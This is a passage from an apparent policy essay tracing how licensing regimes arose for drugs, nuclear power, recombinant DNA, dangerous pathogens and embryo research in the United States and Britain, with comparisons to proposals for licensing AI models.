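Scholars of regulation routinely say that new statutes follow crises. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) questions this, using the 1938 Act as its case. It borrows the phrase "tragedy narrative" for the usual story, in which a dramatic event shows people what an unrestrained market can do and their anger pushes politicians to act. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main cause of the new powers, because they shaped how the public understood the deaths. A former FDA employee summarized his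 argument in the magazine Asterisk.

Newspapers at first played down the deaths. In the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of Carpenter's book, the political scientist Keith Whittington writes that they presented the deaths as a matter of Black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. The first reports from the AMA and Massengill encouraged this by stressing that one group of victims had seen a "Negro" doctor. The Asterisk reviewer writes that most of the dead were in fact Black men, but Whittington calls the newspapers' picture inaccurate, since Massengill sold the elixir nationally for many ailments and a liquid was especially suitable for children. Of the 105 dead, 34 were children, which supports at least his point about children.

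The coverage changed because Maisie Nidiffer wrote to President Roosevelt about the death of her six-year-old daughter, Joan, and enclosed a photograph of the girl, who was white. Secretary Wallace included both in his report on the deaths, and newspapers across the country printed the picture. Wallace presented the deaths as avoidable and a change in the law as the way to prevent more. FDA officials, who had taken reporters along when they seized bottles, now said that the country needed a "governmental licensing system" for new drugs.

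The facts made it much easier for the bill's supporters to frame their case. Cavers points out that animal tests, or even a search of the published research, would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility and said nobody could have foreseen the results, but a senator who repeated this would have been arguing against a very cheap test. The fine over the word "elixir" also made the gap in the law easy to explain to voters. Supporters of AI licensing may not get such a clear case.

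Congress would probably have passed some food and drug law within a few years even without the deaths. The Senate had already passed a bill twice and the House once, the companies expected a law, and the remaining disputes were about advertising and apples. But Cavers, who helped write the original bill, holds the deaths directly responsible for the new-drug section. He says the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed his group's draft in 1933. According to the Asterisk review, the FDA had sought the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Officials may well have wanted it, but they had left it out of their own bill.

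The disaster therefore did more to add a stronger rule to a bill that was already close to passing than to rescue a stalled one. Similarly, a modest AI bill on safety plans or incident reports could gain a licensing clause if a disaster happened after the bill had cleared most of its obstacles but before it became law.

### From prices to safety, 1959 to 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. In 1959 he opened hearings on the drug industry because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements misled them, according to an article by FDA historian John Swann.

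Kefauver's draft bill would have limited drug patents. According to MDedge, a medical news site, a company would have received no patent on a modified version of an existing drug unless it worked significantly better than the original. After three years, any competitor could have sold a patented drug by paying royalties. (This is also called licensing, but it means permission from a patent holder and has nothing to do with safety.) Drug companies fought the bill, and in June 1962 members of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote a much weaker version without him. The FDA had also helped draft reforms, but they had stalled.

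The thalidomide disaster, which happened mostly abroad, saved the bill. Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women in Europe and Australia took for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. An American company, Merrell, had applied to the FDA in 1960 to sell it as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, who thought the evidence of safety was thin. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. As a graduate student in 1937, she had worked on the animal experiments that proved Massengill's solvent was the poison.

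On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's story under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off of Market". Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to him, and Carpenter describes it as timed to influence the bill. Specialists had already known about the deformities for eight months. Under Birkland's definition of a focusing event, officials and the public learn of the harm at the same time, but here the staff of a senator with a stalled bill chose when the American public would learn of it.

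The story grew quickly because some Americans had taken the drug. Merrell had given doctors tablets for trials, which the law allowed before approval. FDA inspectors set out to recover them, and President Kennedy warned people at a press conference that they might have a dangerous drug in their medicine cabinets. The FDA attributes the birth defects of 17 babies born in the United States to thalidomide. In August Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Kefauver added FDA-drafted provisions to his bill, both chambers passed it unanimously on October 2, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months after Mintz's story.

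Before the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object. The amendments required the FDA's approval before anyone could sell a new drug, and the manufacturer had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA also gained authority over clinical trials and manufacturing standards, and regained the authority over prescription drug advertising that it had lost to the FTC in 1938.

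The law that passed did not include Kefauver's limits on patents or his plan for competition after three years. An oral history at the FDA records that most of his pricing amendments were removed before passage, and that there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. The birth defects thalidomide caused gave legislators a compelling reason to require drug testing but no reason to lower prices, so they could respond to the disaster by passing the testing rules and dropping the pricing ones. The sponsor of an AI bill that combined licensing with, say, rules on competition or jobs should expect legislators to keep the parts that address a disaster and drop the rest.

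Critics say the half that survived did not fit the disaster either. In a 2024 article, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide births, and that far more people died over the following six decades because companies developed fewer useful drugs. The first claim is a fair objection to requiring proof of effectiveness. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the 1938 safety rules. But those rules had relied heavily on one stubborn reviewer and had let Merrell distribute tablets to patients during her review, and the 1962 law addressed both weaknesses. The second claim depends on how many drugs companies would otherwise have developed, which nobody can observe. The Asterisk reviewer agrees that lengthy reviews delayed some treatments and that high standards made some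 drugs needlessly expensive to develop, but adds that in recent years the FDA has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator in the world.

The FDA had also been stretching the 1938 Act for years. Whittington describes how its staff came to weigh each drug's benefits against its harms, although the law mentioned only safety, and despite the objection that doctors should judge effectiveness. The 1962 law explicitly authorized a test they had already begun to apply. A notification rule had given agency scientists files on every new drug, which they used to build the case for stricter rules. This is fairly good evidence that a weak law need not prevent a stronger one later, at least when it comes with an expert staff, though in this case the stronger law took 24 years and a second disaster.

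### Britain after thalidomide

Harm alone does not explain when drug laws passed, because thalidomide did more harm in Britain than in the United States, yet Britain acted more slowly. British doctors had prescribed the drug since 1958, and hundreds of affected children survived. Its British seller withdrew it in December 1961. No law required British companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, although makers of vaccines and similar products had needed a license since the 1920s.

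In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, an expert body without legal powers, under the physician Derrick Dunlop. It began its reviews at the start of 1964. The industry's two main trade associations promised that their members would not begin trials on patients or sell a new drug against the committee's advice. Companies sent in their data and generally kept the promise. They had a practical reason to, since the National Health Service paid for most prescriptions and few doctors would have wanted to prescribe a drug the committee had turned down. A firm outside the associations could have ignored the committee.

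Parliament passed the Medicines Act in October 1968, almost seven years after the withdrawal, and its licensing system took effect in 1971. Companies needed a license for each product, and ministers could refuse or revoke the license after considering the product's safety, quality and efficacy. Products already on the market received licenses automatically, and officials reviewed them later. The Act barred ministers from refusing a license because of a drug's price.

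Britain was slower to legislate partly because Parliament had no pending drug bill to which ministers could add a clause, whereas Kefauver already had one in the Senate. The voluntary scheme also made a law less urgent, because new drugs were already being reviewed. By the time ministers legislated, companies had been submitting their data for four years, so the Act mostly made compulsory what they were already doing. Vetoes had little to do with the delay, since a British government with a majority can usually pass the bills it wants.

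## Nuclear licensing: a government monopoly opened to private firms

Congress created licenses for nuclear power plants in 1954, before the country had any commercial plants and therefore before an accident could happen at one. The drug laws of 1902, 1938 and 1962 restricted companies that were already selling medicines, whereas a nuclear license gave electric utilities access to a technology that Congress had made a government monopoly in 1946. The nuclear law is a precedent for supporters of an AI license who do not want to wait for a disaster, but Congress could offer utilities access in exchange for regulation only because of that monopoly.

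### Who would control the atom

In July 1945, before the public knew that an atomic bomb existed, a committee advising President Truman drafted a law to control the technology. The draft proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and sweeping powers over nuclear research (Department of Energy, 2010). Scientists who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on October 3, eight weeks after Hiroshima, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly.

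The May-Johnson bill met nearly all the conditions in Kingdon's theory, including an event nobody could ignore, a finished draft and a president who backed it. It lost Truman's support within two months because the scientists who had built the bomb turned against it.

Some of their leaders, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, accepted the bill, but many researchers thought it would extend the Army's wartime control over their work into peacetime. The four main laboratory sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to Garisto, a science journalist writing for the American Physical Society. Politicians had rarely heard from physicists before and were now eager to meet them.

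The bill's opponents also moved the issue to a new Senate committee. Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural maneuver to hold up May-Johnson in the Senate, but he failed to get a joint committee of both chambers to study the subject. Brien McMahon, a Democrat in his first year as a senator, then got the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. AIP's *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946* dates the committee to October 22 and lists eleven members, including Vandenberg and Johnson. The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

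McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20. It gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners and promised to spread scientific information, both of which scientists had campaigned for. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the committee turned the section on sharing information into one on controlling it. Vandenberg added a military committee to advise the commissioners. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote, the House passed it by 265 to 79, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

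The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it a near-total monopoly, with no place for private, commercial uses of nuclear energy. McMahon's first bill had already proposed a ban on private exploitation, as the Evening Post's *USE OF ATOMIC ENERGY* (1945) reported that September. The Act also set up a permanent Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had sole charge of nuclear bills in both chambers.

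### Why Congress let companies in

Walker and Wellock, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors, describe what followed in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). They explain that officials in the early 1950s feared falling behind Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union, though nobody thought the country urgently needed nuclear electricity. An AEC commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". President Eisenhower also wanted to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good.

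At hearings in 1953, companies told the Joint Committee that industry could make progress only if the government relaxed its secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave them access to technical data and let them build and own reactors, although the government kept ownership of the fuel. The act required the AEC both to encourage private participation and to protect the public from radiation. Congress fought hard over the bill, largely over whether private or public utilities would benefit, and the House passed it by 231 to 154.

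Licensing was therefore part of a law that the industry wanted. AI companies, by contrast, already train and sell models without needing permission. To copy the bargain of 1954, sponsors of an AI bill would have to offer developers something they lack, such as freedom from state AI laws.

### Two permissions for one plant

The 1954 Act required two permissions for each plant. A utility first submitted a safety analysis and applied for a construction permit. Once it had built the plant, the AEC checked whether the plant met its safety requirements and, if so, issued an operating license, which allowed the utility to load fuel and start the reactor. The AEC's staff reviewed each application, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed it separately. The commissioners then decided whether to approve it.

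The AEC knew too little about large reactors to write standards for everything, so it judged applications case by case. At the first step, an applicant had to offer "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. The applicant did not have to submit final technical data yet and could settle the remaining questions during construction.

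A law that licensed both the training and the release of an AI model would also require two decisions, and the regulator would have to make the first before anyone knew what the model could do.

The weakness of a two-step license became clear almost immediately. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee told the AEC that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8.

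The commissioners voted three to one on August 2 to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay a very important program.

Labor unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, though nobody was hurt.

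### The price of insurance

Utilities and manufacturers also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, far more than they offered any other American industry, but a serious accident could cost much more. In 1957 a General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress acted.

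Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Melvin Price sponsored a bill under which the government would cover another $500 million. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident, and Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank check. The total of $560 million became the cap on liability for an accident, but Congress could vote more money for victims.

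Anderson was angry about the Detroit permit and used the insurance bill to change the licensing process. He added provisions that established the advisory committee in law, made its reports on license applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it did not want to endanger the insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. Supporters of strict AI rules could likewise try to add them to any bill that AI companies badly want.

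### Britain after the Windscale fire

Britain's licensing law followed an accident. In October 1957 fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, where the state-owned Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for weapons. Radioactive iodine drifted over the surrounding farms, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. The government published a summary of the official inquiry but kept the full report secret for thirty years.

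Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in July 1959, 21 months after the fire. Anyone who wanted to build or run a reactor needed a site license from a minister, who could attach conditions to it or revoke it. The ministry set up an inspectorate to check the plants, and operators had to arrange insurance for accidents.

The Act did not require a license for the Atomic Energy Authority, which had run the reactor that caught fire at Windscale. Parliament aimed the law mainly at the commercial power stations that the state electricity boards had begun to build. Those stations would have needed safety and insurance rules even without the fire, so Windscale probably affected the law's timing and the mood more than its content. An AI law written after an accident in a government or military project could also exempt the organization that ran the project.

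### One agency, two jobs

In the United States the AEC built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and protected the public from it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's staff with careful rules based on the best science of the time, and they do not accuse the agency of ignoring safety. But the commissioners found it easier to assume that somebody would eventually solve a safety problem than that utilities would build reactors.

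The conflict worsened when reactor orders rose sharply. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew roughly sevenfold. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

The larger reactors also created a new danger. If one lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt and break through the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in the radiation. Safety now depended on emergency systems that would flood the reactor with water. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested such a system on a model core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break before reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor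 in many ways, but the result was unexpected.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and hurriedly issued interim rules. It had earlier moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the fast breeder program. When the results came out, critics demanded a halt to licensing. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

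Other critics attacked the AEC for refusing to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law that required them. In October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry to stop expecting the AEC to fight political battles for it.

Congress had considered separating the two jobs after the Detroit dispute, but the Joint Committee's staff advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could attract qualified people. By the early 1970s both sides had reasons to want a split. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. In 1974 Congress divided the AEC into a research agency and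 the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests, on indirect evidence, that the split made plants safer. Reactors whose operating license reviews took 10 percent longer later reported about 4 percent fewer safety events a month. The result held up under many statistical controls, but it measures the effect of longer reviews, not of the split itself. Some utilities may also have had longer reviews for reasons that affected safety in other ways.

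### How nuclear power lost its good name

Nuclear power in the 1950s is one of the clearest examples of a policy monopoly. A single agency and a single congressional committee controlled nuclear policy, and both wanted more reactors. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their later book, that in 1955 the public expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, but two decades later was just as sure that it was dangerous.

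To trace the change, they sorted magazine articles by whether an industry executive would have been pleased to see the title. Most titles were favorable in the 1950s, but by about the end of the 1960s, roughly ten years before the accident at Three Mile Island, critical titles outnumbered favorable ones. A title is a crude measure of an article, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

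Congressional hearings changed in a similar way. At first the Joint Committee held nearly all of them, and its members mostly wanted to know why the industry was not growing faster. As the press turned critical, other committees began to hold their own hearings and ask about safety and the environment. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees. The old monopoly had already ended when hearings increased again after Three Mile Island.

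The dispute also spread outside Congress. In 1969 Minnesota limited a plant's radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed, but federal courts later ruled that federal law preempted the limit. Environmental groups had more success suing the AEC itself, as the 1971 ruling shows.

The proposal probably dates the change in public opinion too early. Walker and Wellock cite a survey taken after Three Mile Island as the first in which opponents of building more plants outnumbered supporters. Journalists and members of Congress seem to have changed their minds before most of the public did.

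### What Three Mile Island changed

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the core melted. Over the next few days about 144,000 people left the area, many of them after headlines about a possible hydrogen explosion. Very little radiation escaped.

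The NRC could respond without a new law because it already controlled every plant's license. It stopped granting operating licenses and issued no more for full-power operation until August 1980. It toughened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, and created an office to study reports from running plants. Similar malfunctions had happened elsewhere before the accident, but nobody had put the information together.

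Over the next nine years, the NRC granted full-power licenses to more than 40 other reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the 1970s. But utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978, the year before the accident.

One new rule gave states an unexpected veto. After pressure from Congress, the NRC required each utility to work with state and local officials on an evacuation plan for everyone within 10 miles of its plant. New York's government refused to take part in planning for Shoreham, a plant on Long Island that had received its construction permit in 1973. The owner eventually agreed, in return for concessions from the state, never to operate it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just over the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could approve a utility's own plan if officials would not cooperate, and Seabrook opened.

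Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, had gotten through both steps of licensing in four years, from 1956 to 1960, and nobody protested. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973 and did not get their operating license until 1990. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million and Seabrook more than $6 billion, though Seabrook was more than six times as powerful. In the late 1980s the NRC moved to combine the two steps, so that a company could settle most safety questions before it paid for construction.

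Congress and the president have since returned to promoting nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 required the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues found in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the current reforms were making the NRC more efficient, but warned that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence in it.

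## Biotechnology: voluntary rules in place of a licensing law

In 1977 Congress seemed about to regulate every genetic engineering laboratory in the country. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) noted that spring that participants in the debate had nearly agreed some federal law would come and were arguing mostly about how strict to make it. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have required a license. That bill and its rivals had failed by the end of 1978, and Congress has never passed a replacement.

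One reason was that scientists already had safety rules, which they had helped write before Congress took an interest. AI companies also have voluntary rules, including the accord several of them signed with the White House in September 2026. Voluntary rules can take the place of a law, but in Britain they have also led to one.

### The scientists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

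In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes her instructor's alarm that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment.

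Two years later, after other researchers had made the technique much easier, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, though nobody had the power to enforce the pause. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses.

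About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991) recounts the meeting from its tapes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Later in 1975, he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research. The organizers limited the discussion to accidents, excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of people, but by the third day the participants still disagreed about which experiments were dangerous.

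That evening a panel of lawyers spoke to the scientists. One said that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say. Another explained how courts might hold them liable for injuries, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final word on their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning all but four or five participants voted for it. It allowed most work to resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. An NIH committee adopted it the following day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

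### Guidelines for some laboratories

The National Institutes of Health issued its permanent guidelines on June 23, 1976. They banned some experiments and set conditions for others. The riskiest permitted work required sealed, high-security laboratories and weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside them. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes the rules as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

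The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, who could lose their grants for breaking them. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Private companies could ignore the guidelines. Genentech, which planned to make human insulin in bacteria, had opened two months before NIH issued them. Stanford was seeking a patent on the basic technique, and one of the inventors said the university would require companies that used it to follow the guidelines. But Stanford's patent manager had conceded that the main safeguard was the good conduct of scientists.

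Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further. Its council held a hearing on the day NIH released the guidelines. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, recounts that after a second hearing on July 7, the council voted for a six-month moratorium on the experiments and created a board of nine citizens, who questioned experts for five months. Cambridge eventually required every institution in the city, including companies, to meet the NIH guidelines. When neighboring Somerville considered a similar ordinance, a company dropped its plan for a laboratory there, the Harvard Crimson reported in *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation*.

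Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York held hearings too. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by NIH director Fredrickson, calls this "Balkanization" one of the most serious threats of the period. Researchers who feared a different rule in every town had a reason to want a federal law, as long as it preempted local ones.

### The bills of 1977

In July 1976 Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law and listed what the law should contain. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in the next two years. Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's version on April 1, 1977, and then rewrote it.

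His new version required a license in the strict sense. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposed the bill, reports that a federal commission would have licensed laboratories and inspected them. It could have revoked the license of a laboratory that broke the rules and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day. Six of the 11 commissioners had to be non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, and many scientists disliked the idea of outsiders judging their experiments.

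Representative Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, sponsored a separate bill. Burke Zimmerman, who worked on it for the subcommittee, wrote a memo early the next year about what had gone wrong. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman says that nobody in Congress had ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH guidelines. The disagreements were about who would enforce them and whether cities and states could add their own rules.

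Universities cared most about the second question. A week after Kennedy introduced the bill, a Stanford geneticist who had heard that it no longer overrode local law, or barely did, wrote to him to complain that every town would now reopen the debate about safety (Stanford University Medical Center, 1977). Harvard supported the Rogers bill until an amendment weakened its language on national standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Like the utilities in the 1950s, the universities were willing to accept regulation in return for something they wanted, which here was a federal law that overrode local ones. The sponsors lost their support by weakening or removing that provision.

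### Why Congress lost interest

Nobody had fallen ill. Scientists themselves had raised the possibility of danger, and in 1977 they began to lower their estimate of the risk. In June about 50 researchers met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence, including tests on human volunteers. Sullivan reports in *Legislative the Laboratories* that they agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that could cause an epidemic. By October one of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause was writing that three years of experience had changed their view of the risk.

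The Falmouth finding covered only one strain, but almost everybody used that strain, and the frightening stories had been about it. Experts on viruses and plant diseases still disputed parts of the guidelines that December. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted specialists in infectious disease, who could have told them earlier how unlikely an epidemic was.

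By the summer, scientists were also lobbying against the bills, including many who had asked Congress for uniform national rules in the spring. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, campaigned against any law. In late September Kennedy withdrew his support from his own bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credits this to the scientists' campaign. Zimmerman also blames Congress. He thought that many of the scientists misunderstood administrative law, and that the House bill had stalled because members kept amending its procedural details. Both explanations fit the record, but the scientists' campaign better explains the outcome in the Senate, and the amendments the outcome in the House.

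The bills' supporters did get a scandal, over a breach of the NIH rules at the University of California, San Francisco. In early 1977 researchers there were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, and one of them used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the team learned of the breach on February 4 and kept working with the clones for several more weeks before destroying them. To an observer in a neighboring laboratory, it seemed "almost chic" not to know the rules. Senators questioned the scientists and Fredrickson about the case in November. The case was good evidence that competition could undermine voluntary rules, but it did not work as a focusing event because it had harmed no one.

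House staff then tried a much smaller bill. It would have applied the guidelines' safety requirements to everyone for two years, with fines of $5,000 and a commission to study what should come next, but it did not require a license. Fredrickson endorsed it, but universities still wanted stronger preemption, environmental groups still opposed it, and the bill never became law. Administration lawyers had also looked at an old statute on communicable diseases and thought it would work legally, but officials worried that using it would lead to regulation of many other activities.

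In January 1979 NIH put into effect revised guidelines that exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others and provided for regular updates. The government also gave the public more seats on the NIH committee and told the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their existing powers over companies. By then most people who had wanted a law had either got what they needed without one or stopped worrying.

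### Old laws for new products

The question returned in the 1980s, when companies were ready to sell engineered medicines and to release engineered plants and microbes outdoors. The Reagan administration answered it without going to Congress by publishing the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which divided regulation among existing agencies. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1989), the framework's two main principles were that agencies would regulate products regardless of the technique used to make them, and that existing statutes were adequate, though some microbes would need additional rules under those statutes.

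Many biotechnology products therefore did need government permission. A company that made a medicine in engineered bacteria had to get the FDA's approval, as it would for any new drug, and one that sold an engineered microbe as a pesticide had to register it with the EPA. Congress had passed the laws behind these requirements years before, mostly for reasons unrelated to biotechnology.

The existing statutes were weakest in covering research, including outdoor experiments. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, argued that the government was using statutes designed for finished products to regulate science. An earlier committee of 18 agencies had found that the statutes did not cover research adequately. One applied to "chemical substances", which might not include a living organism, and another applied only to organisms that could harm plants. The agencies were also poorly coordinated.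 Hoffmann (1989) describes how the White House planned a board that could review the agencies' work, but instead set up a less powerful committee to coordinate them. By 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend the committee's meetings.

These faults never produced enough pressure for a new law. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded in 1989 that coordination did not yet need legislation, but advised Congress to keep watching for gaps. According to the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), the agencies were still relying on their existing statutes three decades after the framework began.

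An administration could try the same approach with AI, and it would work for some uses. The FDA, for example, already reviews medical devices that contain AI. The government could assign biotechnology to existing agencies because most of its products fell into categories that already required permission, but general-purpose AI models do not fall into such categories.

### Plague by mail

Until 1996 Americans could send dangerous germs to one another with almost no federal oversight. Laboratories needed no license or registration to ship them and did not have to report the transfer, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us*.

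In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, bought $300 worth of the bacteria that cause plague. He inspected wells and tanks for a food testing company and used its certification without permission to place the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. The seller, a large nonprofit collection in Maryland, mailed him the bacteria. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation. Prosecutors had to rely on a false statement, as they did with Massengill's "elixir", because the dangerous act was legal.

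Congress added a short section on germs to the antiterrorism bill it was already writing after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, and President Clinton signed the law in April 1996. The resulting rules covered "select agents", a list of the germs and toxins most dangerous to the public. From April 1997, anyone who wanted to send or receive one had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC could first inspect the laboratory to see whether it met the criteria, so registration worked as a license.

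The rules applied only to transfers, so a person who already had anthrax did not have to tell anyone. At a U.S. House hearing before the anthrax attacks, subcommittee chairman Fred Upton warned that controls on who could possess these agents were inadequate. Congress did not close the gap until after October 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax in four letters. Twenty-two people became ill and five died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*.

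The Patriot Act, passed the same month, made it a crime for certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, to possess select agents. In June 2002 Congress passed a longer act that extended the rules to possession and use. It first required laboratories to report which agents they had, and then required the Agriculture and Health departments to write safety standards, which took effect in February 2003.

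The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had legitimate access to anthrax, so a rule about who may possess it would probably not have stopped him. As in 1962, Congress adopted the measure that specialists had already identified. The 1996 rules made that easier because they had already established a list of agents, a registry and an office to run it.

### Embryo research in Britain

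Britain introduced licensing for embryo research and fertility clinics without an accident to prompt it. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born there in 1978. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. When a member of Parliament asked two years later for all such work to be licensed, the health minister Kenneth Clarke replied that the government would wait for the committee's report, according to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament.

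The Warnock report, published in July 1984, recommended a law that would set up a body to license clinics and research, and would ban research on embryos more than 14 days old. Many members of Parliament thought this far too permissive and wanted to stop embryo research altogether.

Officials at the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, responded by proposing a voluntary licensing scheme with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011). According to a November 1984 memo, a government minister worried about calls for a moratorium was thinking of asking them for the same thing. The Voluntary Licensing Authority inspected and licensed clinics and laboratories but had no legal power to close them.

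Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, introduced a bill in December 1984 to ban embryo research. The House of Commons backed it in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. Opponents then made long speeches until the bill ran out of time, according to *How Did We Get Here?*, Progress Educational Trust's report of a talk by Peter Braude, one of the scientists who lobbied against the bill.

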